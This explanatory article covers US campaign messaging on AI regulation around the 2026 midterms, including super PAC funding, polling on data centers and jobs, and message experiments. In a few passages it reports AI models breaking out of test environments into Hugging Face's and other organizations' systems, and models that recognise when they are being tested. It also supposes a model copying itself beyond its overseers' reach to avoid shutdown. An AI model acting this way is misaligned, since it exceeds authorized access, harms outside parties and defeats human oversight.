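# Campaign messages for AI regulation: catastrophic risk versus child safety, jobs and data centers

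## Who has to choose a message, and what are the choices?

Campaign messages for AI regulation are the arguments that US candidates and political committees use to win voters' support for government rules on artificial intelligence. Spending on these messages became serious in the congressional midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that fight over AI policy, calls that day the first general-election test for AI political money. Several committees spent millions to elect people who would regulate AI, and a rival network, with money from AI investors, spent millions on candidates it preferred.

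Everyone who campaigns for AI regulation has to choose which danger to talk about. One option is catastrophic risk, which is the danger that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For example, a terrorist group could use a very capable model to design a virus that kills millions of people. In that case the AI would have done exactly what its users wanted. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. For example, a system that a company has put in charge of its research could copy itself onto outside computers, where the company's engineers cannot shut it down.

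The other option is to campaign on near-term harms, which voters already experience or expect soon: chatbots harming children, job loss, higher power bills and concentrated corporate power. For example, a household might pay more for electricity after its utility builds new lines to serve a data center, one of the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. "Near-term" is slightly misleading, because some AI researchers expect a catastrophe within ten years. The difference is that voters can check these harms against their own lives, whereas they have to take someone's word for the risk of extinction.

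Both kinds of harm trace back to the same few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Frontier developers are also among the political funders on both sides.

### The committees and who pays for them

Much of the advertising came from super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They date from 2010. That January, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* recounts, the Supreme Court permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*. A federal appeals court then ruled that the government could not cap contributions to groups that make only "independent expenditures". USAFacts' *Super PAC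 definition* describes these as uncoordinated spending on ads or other messages that expressly urge the election or defeat of a particular candidate. Even an ad made at a candidate's suggestion counts as coordinated. Ordinary PACs, unlike super PACs, may give money directly to candidates and parties, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*.

Candidates can use a redbox to signal to outside groups which messages to use without contacting them privately. A redbox is a section of a party or campaign website that anyone can read. Outside groups still choose their own messages, which may differ from the candidate's. For example, a candidate can spend the autumn talking about hospital costs while a super PAC that supports her runs ads about chatbots.

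Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but those reports do not always show where the money started, because a company can give to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC in the nonprofit's name. This matters for AI because one of the largest networks has a nonprofit at its center.

That network is Public First, the biggest of the pro-regulation groups. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* describes Public First Action as a bipartisan nonprofit that advocates for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. It has ties to three PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; and Public First PAC, which supports both. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, co-founded it. Anthropic initially gave $20 million,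 and Gage puts its total at $40 million by early November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to the network's PACs.

According to Gage, the network believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that frontier developers need binding rules now, and that both parties have to take responsibility for the issue. Anthropic, which is paying for the campaign, is itself a frontier developer. Public First's opponents argue that regulation protects the companies already on top, and they can cite Anthropic's funding as support.

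Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that attacks candidates backed by the AI industry, regardless of party. Its money comes from AI-industry employees and two unions of teachers and academics, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group of OpenAI employees said in July 2026 that they would pool more than $200,000 for it. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group's first general-election targets were two Republicans and a Democrat, all of whom the industry's super PAC had supported.

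Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Gage places it in the same faction as Guardrails Alliance and lists the faction's backers as tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Both groups argue that the problem is less the technology than who owns and profits from it, and that politicians must stand up to those owners. Commentators call this message populist. Press trackers tend to group both organizations with Public First as "pro-safety", a label that Gage thinks hides a disagreement. Public First could in principle be content with Anthropic as a very large company that is careful and well regulated, while a populist would still object to a company that large.

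Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that had raised more than $140 million by October 2026, opposes all three. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, accounted for $50 million of that. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network had announced $50 million from the couple, but the second payment never arrived. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in an internal message that they had no plans to give more because the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the decision. The employees' pooled donation cannot have been the cause because it came after Brockman's message, but staff had also criticized his gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation.

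Leading the Future argues that AI will bring abundance, that regulation helps both incumbents and China, and that one federal law should replace the rules of the fifty states. This last aim is called preemption, which means that a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. The network also says it supports federal regulation of AI, so a candidate it backs can truthfully tell voters that she is for regulating AI. Voters can learn little from that statement alone about which rules she supports.

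### Three decisions inside one ad

Arguments about "the message" often treat three decisions as one. A campaign decides what an ad is about and what reason to give for regulating AI, and somebody decides which law to ask for.

Ruth Calder is an invented House candidate in a closely divided district. Her ad shows a retired couple at their kitchen table with an electricity bill, and a new data center visible through the window. The ad's subject is the cost of electricity, and the reason she gives for regulation is corporate power: "These companies won't police themselves, so we have to." Her policy paper, which few voters will open, promises a law to guard against catastrophe that the ad doesn't mention. The law would require frontier developers to submit their strongest models to outside testing before release and let the government block the dangerous ones.

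If Calder keeps the ad and the reason word for word but changes the law, promising instead that data centers will pay for their own power lines, voters may like the same thirty-second ad just as much. The new law arguably serves the couple at the table better, but it no longer protects against catastrophe. Critics of everyday messages worry about this and call it dilution, meaning the loss of safeguards against catastrophic risk that may follow when a campaign is fought on other harms.

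Calder could instead keep the kitchen table and the testing law but change her reason, saying that the scientists who build these systems fear losing control of them. This reason fits her law much better than the earlier one, but some viewers will wonder what it has to do with the electricity bill.

A candidate can also pair a frightening message with a modest policy. Calder could open with a researcher's warning that AI may kill everyone, then ask only for an age limit on companion chatbots. A super PAC that cares only about how she will vote on testing might decide not to mention AI and run an ad on her record with veterans instead.

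This distinction helps in reading the evidence. Pollsters who ask which AI harm worries people most learn about subjects. In a message test, researchers randomly assign people to see different arguments and compare their answers or actions, so most of these tests provide evidence about reasons. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial as they listen to record their reactions moment by moment, which can show the phrase at which an audience loses interest. None of these methods can show whether a law will follow, or which one. Calder would settle that after the election with colleagues, committee staff and lobbyists, most of whom never saw the ad.

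### How voters came to see the harms

The public learned about AI's harm to children largely through lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented personas, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicidal thoughts of their son Adam, who died at 16. OpenAI denied responsibility. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. The lawsuits let campaigners point to named parents and their stories, which forecasts cannot provide, although the allegations in a complaint are not court findings.

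The backlash against data centers grew locally during 2025. That August, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center project after residents objected to the water and power it would use. In November, Democrats took two seats on the Georgia commission that sets electricity rates, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centers came up repeatedly. By the spring of 2026, the protests had reached state capitols. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) illustrates its account of the industry's election spending with a demonstrator protesting a Utah data center in Salt Lake City on May 23. On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, almost 20 of them in Ohio.

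Loss of control had no comparable event until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of real organizations during tests. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s AI Models Hacks Three Organizations* (2026) counts three such organizations. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to an Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026).

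These incidents were loss of control on a small scale. The models' makers had not authorized what the models did, and the outsiders affected had not agreed to take part. But the companies could still halt the tests, and nobody died. A campaigner could fairly call the incidents a warning but not a catastrophe.

They also did not point voters or politicians toward one policy. Safety campaigners could cite the Hugging Face break-in in favor of restrictions, but others used it to argue against them. Within days of the break-in, the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* traces the alliance to a complaint that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because the Trump administration had made the developers of American frontier models limit those models' cybersecurity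 abilities. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as lobbying against limits on open models.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. According to Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, he pointed to the summer's break-ins as a sign of what was coming. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the odds that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 percent.

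Coxon's charge was narrower than many retellings of it. He gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, but said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would come next, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said that working with models that can tell when they are being tested had become routine. He was describing incentives and the difficulty of monitoring these systems, not reporting misconduct, so the word "whistleblower", which much of the press used, suggests more than he claimed.

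The reaction in Congress shows that lawmakers can share a reason to regulate AI without agreeing on a law. Tharp (2026), in *Washington wakes to the politics of doom*, counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who issued statements within 48 hours. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill with Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan select committee, and Senator Michael Bennet revived his plan for an independent agency to regulate large technology companies. Republican leaders mostly resisted. House Speaker Mike Johnson said action by Congress would hand the AI race to China, and President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Tharp also notes that at least four other insiders had quit and issued public warnings over the previous few years, to little effect, and he does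 not claim to know why this warning drew more attention.

Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any outside organization. On September 24, however, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm called DEY., which represents many prominent advocates of AI safety, had been booking his interviews. A forum user reposted its summary as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026). An unnamed source also told the publication that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement. Conservative media treated the report as exposing Coxon. A typical headline was *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026).

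The allegation about Soares is the more serious one, because advance bookings for him would mean that the firm knew what was coming. Publicists routinely book interviews for people whose posts have just spread around the world, so booking them for Coxon would mean at most that his denial was false. Both allegations rest on unnamed sources, and neither affects whether Coxon was right about the risk. But when voters cannot check a warning themselves, their response depends heavily on whether they trust the person giving it, so opponents had good reason to pursue the allegations.

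The resignation got much less attention on the campaign trail than in Washington. Six days after it, Tharp could find only a handful of Senate candidates in battleground states who had said anything about Coxon or AI safety. He checked the websites of 26 candidates in 13 fairly close Senate races. Six named AI as an issue or priority, and another three mentioned data centers but not AI. His likely explanation is salience, meaning how much an issue affects a person's vote, as distinct from their opinion on it. For example, a voter could believe Coxon's warning and still choose a senator based on grocery prices.

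## How much do voters care about AI, and which harms worry them?

Polls of US voters in autumn 2026 found opinion heavily in favor of regulating AI. Results on how much the issue had counted in people's votes ranged from 1 percent to 56 percent in polls taken within a few weeks of each other, and each side of the argument quoted the figures that suited its case.

### Support for regulation

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, just over two weeks after Coxon resigned. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 91 percent considered AI guardrails important, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed development.

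The 91 percent figure is of little use for choosing a message, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing that guardrails are important, and the word fits almost any harm. A parent who has read about the death of Megan Garcia's son and an engineer frightened by Coxon's posts would both say yes, but the parent might have in mind an age limit on companion chatbots and the engineer a ban on superintelligence. The question about standards is more demanding because it includes a tradeoff, though a mild one. Leading the Future argues that regulation helps China, and a question that described the tradeoff in those terms would probably get less than 86 percent agreement.

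Support for AI regulation was already strong the winter before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's warning, and one poll taken afterwards can't show that those events caused figures this high. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

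Agree-or-disagree questions tend to overstate support, because some people agree with nearly any statement. Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, which is harder to answer without thinking. They showed each respondent pairs of made-up regulatory proposals and asked which one in each pair they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The experiment combined these features at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one added to a proposal's appeal.

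Respondents chose the safety-first proposals about 56 percent of the time and the alternatives about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for the other two features were each about a quarter as large. The 56 percent majority is much smaller than Quinnipiac's 86 percent, although it pools all seven countries, and Americans were among those who favored safety most strongly. It may be the better guide to how people behave once a campaign makes them weigh one good thing against another. Americans also preferred government to company control but had no clear preference between national and international rules, so the study gives less support to campaigners who want a treaty.

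Support for regulation rose with age, education, income and how risky people thought AI was. Political ideology, trust in government and occupation made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg read the occupation result as a sign that worry about jobs is spread across the whole workforce. It could also mean that worry about jobs has little to do with why people want regulation, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

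Their finding on ideology pools seven countries with very different parties, but a poll of American voters is consistent with it. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that in March 2026 only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, and that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to feel more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life.

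### Data centers, and what people dislike about them

Pollsters have tracked opposition to data centers more closely than any other opinion about AI. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) counted 145 polls on the subject in 2026. The opposition is also new, since the public was still evenly split on data centers in a September 2025 Heatmap poll, with 44 percent in support (Brookings, *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

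*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, by the polling firm Change Research, reports voters' views on building data centers across the United States. In March 2025, 65 percent were in favor and 14 percent against. By December, 45 percent were in favor and 42 percent against, and in April 2026 about 36 percent were in favor and 53 percent against. About two thirds of the fall in support came before the election year began, so candidates who ran against data centers were mostly following opinion. Opposition kept growing during the campaign. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports a rise from 49 percent early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer in Annenberg polls.

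Opposition is even higher when people are asked about a data center in their own community. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data center in a May Gallup survey. In September, Quinnipiac found 72 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor. NBC News and CBS News both reported 76 percent opposition in Election Day exit polls, but the two networks have long shared one exit poll, so this is probably a single measurement.

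These figures can be compared over time only if the questions ask about data centers at the same distance from the voter. When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, they split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed one in their own town. A chart that started with the national question and ended with the local one would show opposition rising 25 points even if nobody had changed their mind. When the question was about local data centers both times, opposition went from about 70 percent in May to 76 percent in November, though the November figure covers only people who voted.

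Democrats were more opposed to local data centers than Republicans by 20 points or more in two polls, but the polls differ widely on the level of Republican opposition. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. In a summer poll for Politico by the research firm Public First, which is separate from the PAC network of the same name, 53 percent of Harris voters and only 33 percent of Trump's 2024 voters opposed one within three miles of home. Some pollsters offer a neutral answer, which lowers the figures for both sides and may account for part of the difference. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* adds that hostility had grown faster among Democrats.

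AI is only part of what people dislike about data centers. The polling firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters nationally in late October, and OpenAI paid for the survey. When asked what worried them about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent strain on the grid, 15 percent the harms of AI and 13 percent water use. The concerns about electricity and water would apply nearly as well to other industrial sites that use a lot of both.

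Electricity may matter less than people say it does. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes polling from the spring in which the best predictor of support for a nearby data center was whether people thought it would make their community a better or worse place to live. That judgment includes noise, traffic, jobs and how the place looks. People may still name electricity because a bill is an easier reason to give an interviewer than a general sense that the town will get worse. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported in September that an AP-NORC poll also found more concern about the wider environment than a year earlier.

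### Jobs, companies and loss of control

Some of the hostility to data centers may be hostility to AI itself. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports on a Newsweek discussion held a week after the election. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described focus groups in which people called data centers "soulless" places where nobody works. Some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. When he explained that data centers run GPS and Netflix, they answered that those already worked fine. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought that wider anxieties about AI and a long-standing distrust of technology companies had influenced how people saw the facilities.

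Participants in the discussion also described fear about jobs, but gave no percentages. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and elsewhere, had met young union members in Michigan who were afraid for careers they had just begun. Some worried about going into debt to learn a skill that AI would then make worthless. Persily heard similar fears from Stanford students, including good programmers. That people at such different points in the labor market shared the worry fits Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that occupation made no difference. But campaign advisers and professors don't meet a representative sample of the public, so their accounts cannot show how common the fear is.

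Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on now that they had won, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. That is encouraging for the populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, because politicians of both parties already attack those industries. But the question assumed a crackdown, so the answers rank targets without showing how many voters want one. TrueDot's survey may be more telling. About 28 percent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the data centers themselves, so for those voters the grievance was partly about who gets to decide.

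Pollsters have to word questions about "losing control" carefully, because a respondent who says yes to a loosely worded one may be expressing either a belief about what AI systems will do or a feeling about their own life. Mamo described that feeling, saying that voters were angry because the world seemed to be speeding up and slipping out of their hands.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is closer to the second meaning. They ran it separately for AI at work, in policing and in war, and introduced each with a balanced account of benefits and risks. Job losses fall under the first, and weapons that escape human control under the third. The preference for safety was about as strong in all three, though it should have been much stronger for war if people matched their caution to the size of the danger. Respondents who thought AI unpredictable did favor safety more, as did those who expected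 it to affect them personally. Most people seem to have one general level of caution about AI. A campaign can appeal to that caution by citing almost any harm, but voters probably have not ranked the harms by how many people they could kill.

Only questions asked in the same words before and after July can show whether fear of loss of control or extinction rose after the summer's incidents, because changed wording can easily produce a false trend. Far more people will say they are "at least somewhat concerned" about extinction than will pick it as their greatest worry from a list of ten. Comparing the first figure from one year with the second from the next would make fear appear to fall sharply, and the reverse comparison would make it appear to rise sharply. A question about voting in TrueDot's own survey shows how large the effect of wording can be.

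### One election, and figures from 1 to 56 percent

Pollsters tried to measure how much AI or data centers mattered to voters in at least seven polls in the weeks around the midterms. Buchanan gave Cygnal's post-election figure at the Newsweek discussion, and EconoTimes reports those from Gallup and AP-NORC. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses NBC's October poll, and the rest come from Lundry. The table orders the figures by size.

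| Poll | Timing | What respondents did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | After the election | Said what drove their vote | AI: 1%, last of all the options |
| NBC News | October | Named the most important issue facing the country | AI data centers: 3% |
| TrueDot.ai | Late October | Named the most important issue in their vote | Data centers: 3%, 14th of 15 |
| AP Voter Poll | Election | Rated how much each issue mattered | AI data centers: about 25% "crucial" |
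| Gallup | October 1–19 | Rated each issue's importance to their vote for Congress | Data center construction: 30% "extremely important" |
| AP-NORC | October 8–12 | Said which issues were among the most important | AI: 35% |
| NBC News exit poll | Election Day | Rated each issue as a factor in their vote for Congress | AI and data centers: 23% "crucial", another 33% "major" |

The figures differ widely, mainly because some of the questions allow one answer and others allow many. Suppose Lorraine, a retired bus driver in Ruth Calder's district, has seen her electricity bill rise by a third. She blames the new data center for some of the increase, and she also disliked what she read about Coxon. If Cygnal asks what drove her vote, she says the cost of living. If AP-NORC asks which issues are among the most important to her, she includes AI with several others. If an exit pollster asks whether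 AI was a factor in her vote, she says it was a major one. She answers honestly each time, yet she is counted in the 35 and 56 percent but not in the 1 percent.

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, compared with 90 percent for government corruption, 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 percent for the war in Iran and 73 percent for immigration enforcement. The average voter gave one of those two ratings to nearly four of the five issues, so the 56 percent figure doesn't show that a majority voted on AI.

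The AP Voter Poll shows the same effect within a single survey. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that it covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and that about 4 in 10 named the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That left about 30 percent for all other issues combined, including immigration, health care and abortion. Yet about a quarter of the people surveyed called AI data centers crucial.

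TrueDot tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in the second half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. Because the split was random, the 24-point gap comes from the question. People who are asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered at least somewhat, but many will say it didn't matter if they are offered that answer first. OpenAI, which paid for the survey, had an obvious interest in a low number, but the survey also produced the high one, and the random split protects the comparison from the sponsor's preferences.

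The figures of 1 to 3 percent estimate how many people would rank AI or data centers above every other issue. They are a poor guide to how many people took the subject into account, especially for data centers, because voters worried about power bills will often name the cost of living instead. The 56 percent figure shows that the subject had reached most voters by Election Day, which would not have been true two years earlier, but it does not show that 56 percent, or 6 percent, would have voted differently without it.

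The figures in the middle of the table are the most reliable. Three surveys asked voters to rate each issue separately, and 23, about 25 and 30 percent gave the top rating to data centers, or to AI and data centers together. Different pollsters rarely agree this closely on this subject, and a campaign that wants a single number should probably say that about a quarter of voters felt strongly about the issue. More felt strongly about some other issues, such as Iran, which 47 percent rated extremely important in Gallup's October survey.

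None of these polls quite measures how many people care about AI safety. Gallup asked about the construction of data centers, and TrueDot asked only about data centers. Lundry says the exit-poll question was about "AI and data centers", whereas Reason says it was about AI data centers. If Reason is right, a voter motivated by extinction risk who had no view on power lines would have had no obvious way to say so. The Cygnal and AP-NORC questions named AI itself, but they used opposite formats and produced results of 1 percent and 35 percent respectively.

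### Can an issue that few rank first decide an election?

AI could decide a close race even if most voters don't care about it. Suppose 300,000 people vote in Calder's district and 3 percent of them, or 9,000, choose mainly on AI or data centers. Suppose also that 6,000 of those would have voted for her anyway, and that the issue persuades half of the other 3,000 to switch from her opponent. Each of these 1,500 switches costs her opponent a vote and gains her one, so her margin improves by 3,000 votes, or one percentage point. Some House races are closer than that. With Cygnal's 1 percent and the same proportions, her margin improves by a third of a point, which would matter only in a near tie.

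This is the argument for courting a small group of intense voters, and American gun politics is the usual example. Large majorities tell pollsters they want background checks on all gun sales, but the gun owners who vote on the issue have long had more influence on Congress. The argument depends on the intense voters leaning one way. If half of them wanted the data center for its construction work and tax revenue, Calder would lose about as many votes as she gained. They do seem to lean one way on data centers, since nearly all local ballot measures went against development. Intense voters also have influence outside elections, because they go to council meetings, give money and write to their representatives, while most of the other 97 percent do not.

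There is also evidence that the issue moved few votes. According to Reason, Democratic and Republican operatives told the *New York Post* just before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly. Lundry, whose tracker recorded repeated local defeats for data centers, still says the election was about affordability and that data centers were the part voters could see and vote against. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

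Most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but that doesn't show that the opposition benefited Democrats, as CBS also says it did. Suppose the electorate was 40 percent Democrats, 25 percent independents and 35 percent Republicans. These shares are invented, but combined with CBS's figures for each group, they give exactly the 76 percent opposed that the exit poll found. If all Democrats and Republicans voted for their own party, independents split evenly and data centers changed nobody's vote, Democratic candidates would still win about 59 percent of the people who opposed data centers, because more Democrats than Republicans oppose them.

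A similar doubt applies to a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Democratic advantage of 21 points on data centers among voters in battleground areas. Some of that lead was probably general goodwill toward the party, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. In September the health research organization KFF found almost the same gap on health care costs, where registered voters trusted Democrats over Republicans by 42 percent to 22. Health care is a traditional Democratic strength, so a similar lead on a new subject is still an achievement.

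Reason's columnist, who favors building data centers, still argues that they mattered. He concedes that the 3 percent in NBC's October poll was small, but says no one would have given that answer in 2024. He also suggests that the issue may have stopped separating the candidates because all of them had turned against data centers. Voters who care a lot about an issue can't use it to choose between two candidates who promise the same thing, so they would truthfully tell a pollster that it didn't influence their choice.

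This problem affects AI regulation even more than data centers, because candidates backed by Leading the Future can also say that they support federal rules. A low salience score can therefore mean either that voters didn't care about the issue or that the candidates' positions sounded too similar to affect their choice. TrueDot's results hint at the second explanation. Only 3 percent of its respondents called data centers the most important issue in their vote, but 10 percent picked them as a priority for Washington in 2027, a question that wasn't tied to any candidate. That was still far behind the economy at 38 percent and grocery costs at 27 percent. A message test is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

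## Which messages move people in controlled tests?

Campaigns use message tests to find out whether an argument changes what voters think or do. Suppose Calder's staff recruit 2,000 voters, and a computer randomly assigns each to one of two groups. One group watches her ad about the electricity bill, and the control group watches an ad for coffee. Everyone then says whom they plan to vote for. If 46 percent of the first group and 43 percent of the control group choose Calder, the ad's estimated effect is 3 percentage points. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike in age, party and everything else, so a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the ad.

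A three-point gap isn't large enough here to show that the ad worked. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would produce a gap at least that big nearly one time in five even if the ad did nothing. Calder's staff could be confident only about gaps of more than about 4 points. Comparing two of her ads with each other would take an even larger sample, because the effects of two competent ads for the same candidate usually differ less from each other than from the effect of a coffee ad.

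What researchers measure matters as much as how many people they sample. They can ask how worried people are, whether they support a law, or whether they intend to act, and sometimes they can observe whether people do act. Worry is the easiest of these to record, but it doesn't necessarily lead to the others. Someone may be frightened by the idea of extinction and still do nothing because they can't see what they could do, whereas they could go to a county hearing on a data center. A poll about worry also can't show how much a message would increase it, and a message can't increase it much if nearly everyone is already worried.

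### Promising to sign and signing

In an experiment about jobs, there was a very wide gap between what people intended to do and what they did. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, including 3,979 Americans. Each respondent read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician warned that AI and automation would cut jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. The balanced one combined the two. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

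Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. This is a sizable effect for a single short text, but participants had to pass a quiz, and most television viewers pay less attention than that.

The researchers then offered three real petitions on Change.org, one matching each statement. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3 to 3.5 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which is a fair summary of the three statements together. But a candidate like Calder would be giving the pessimistic statement, which would increase people's demand for action without significantly changing their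 willingness to sign a petition.

Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did, or about one in fourteen of those who said they would. Some of the drop occurred because the link appeared only at the end of the survey and led to another website. The researchers had wanted to put it next to the question, but the polling company didn't allow that. But voting also happens on another day and in another place, so the drop is still relevant to campaigns.

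The effect on opinion did not last either. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later, the groups that had read different statements no longer differed in what they wanted from government. Events in between, including Donald Trump's election, may have contributed, but Battiston and colleagues note that such effects are usually short-lived. A campaign that relies on such an effect would have to repeat its message until people vote.

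The statements also had little influence on which laws people wanted. Support for regulation, redistribution and education policies rose slightly and by similar amounts after any statement, even the optimistic one. Perhaps just raising the subject made people think that government should act. If so, the reason a campaign gives for regulating AI has less effect on which laws voters will accept than campaigners may think.

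### Comparing the harms with each other

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports the results. The lab had registered its plans in advance, which stops researchers from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

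The post gives no formula for its scores, but a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. The scores might show how much each text raised willingness to act above that of a control group, as a share of the largest increase. The extinction text would then have had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental text. That would be almost 3 percentage points if the environmental text raised willingness by 20 points, or less than 1 point if it raised willingness by 5.

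Alternatively, researchers might take several measures, set the highest-scoring harm on each to 100 and the lowest to 0, and average the results. Extinction could then get its 14 by finishing last on two measures and scoring 42 on a third. The real differences could be tiny under this method, because it stretches any gap to fill the whole range. An average willingness of 3.4 on a five-point scale would become 100 and an average of 3.2 would become 0. Extinction comes last under either method, but a campaign that said extinction messages work one seventh as well as environmental ones would be assuming that the researchers used the first method.

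The lab also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed, compared with 3 percent in the jobs experiment. An easier way to sign, a more appealing petition or more than a year of news about AI could each explain the difference. The signing rate covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which text produced the most signatures. The lab's earlier funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups per country. If the finished trial also had eight, each held about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would need to differ by about 6 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

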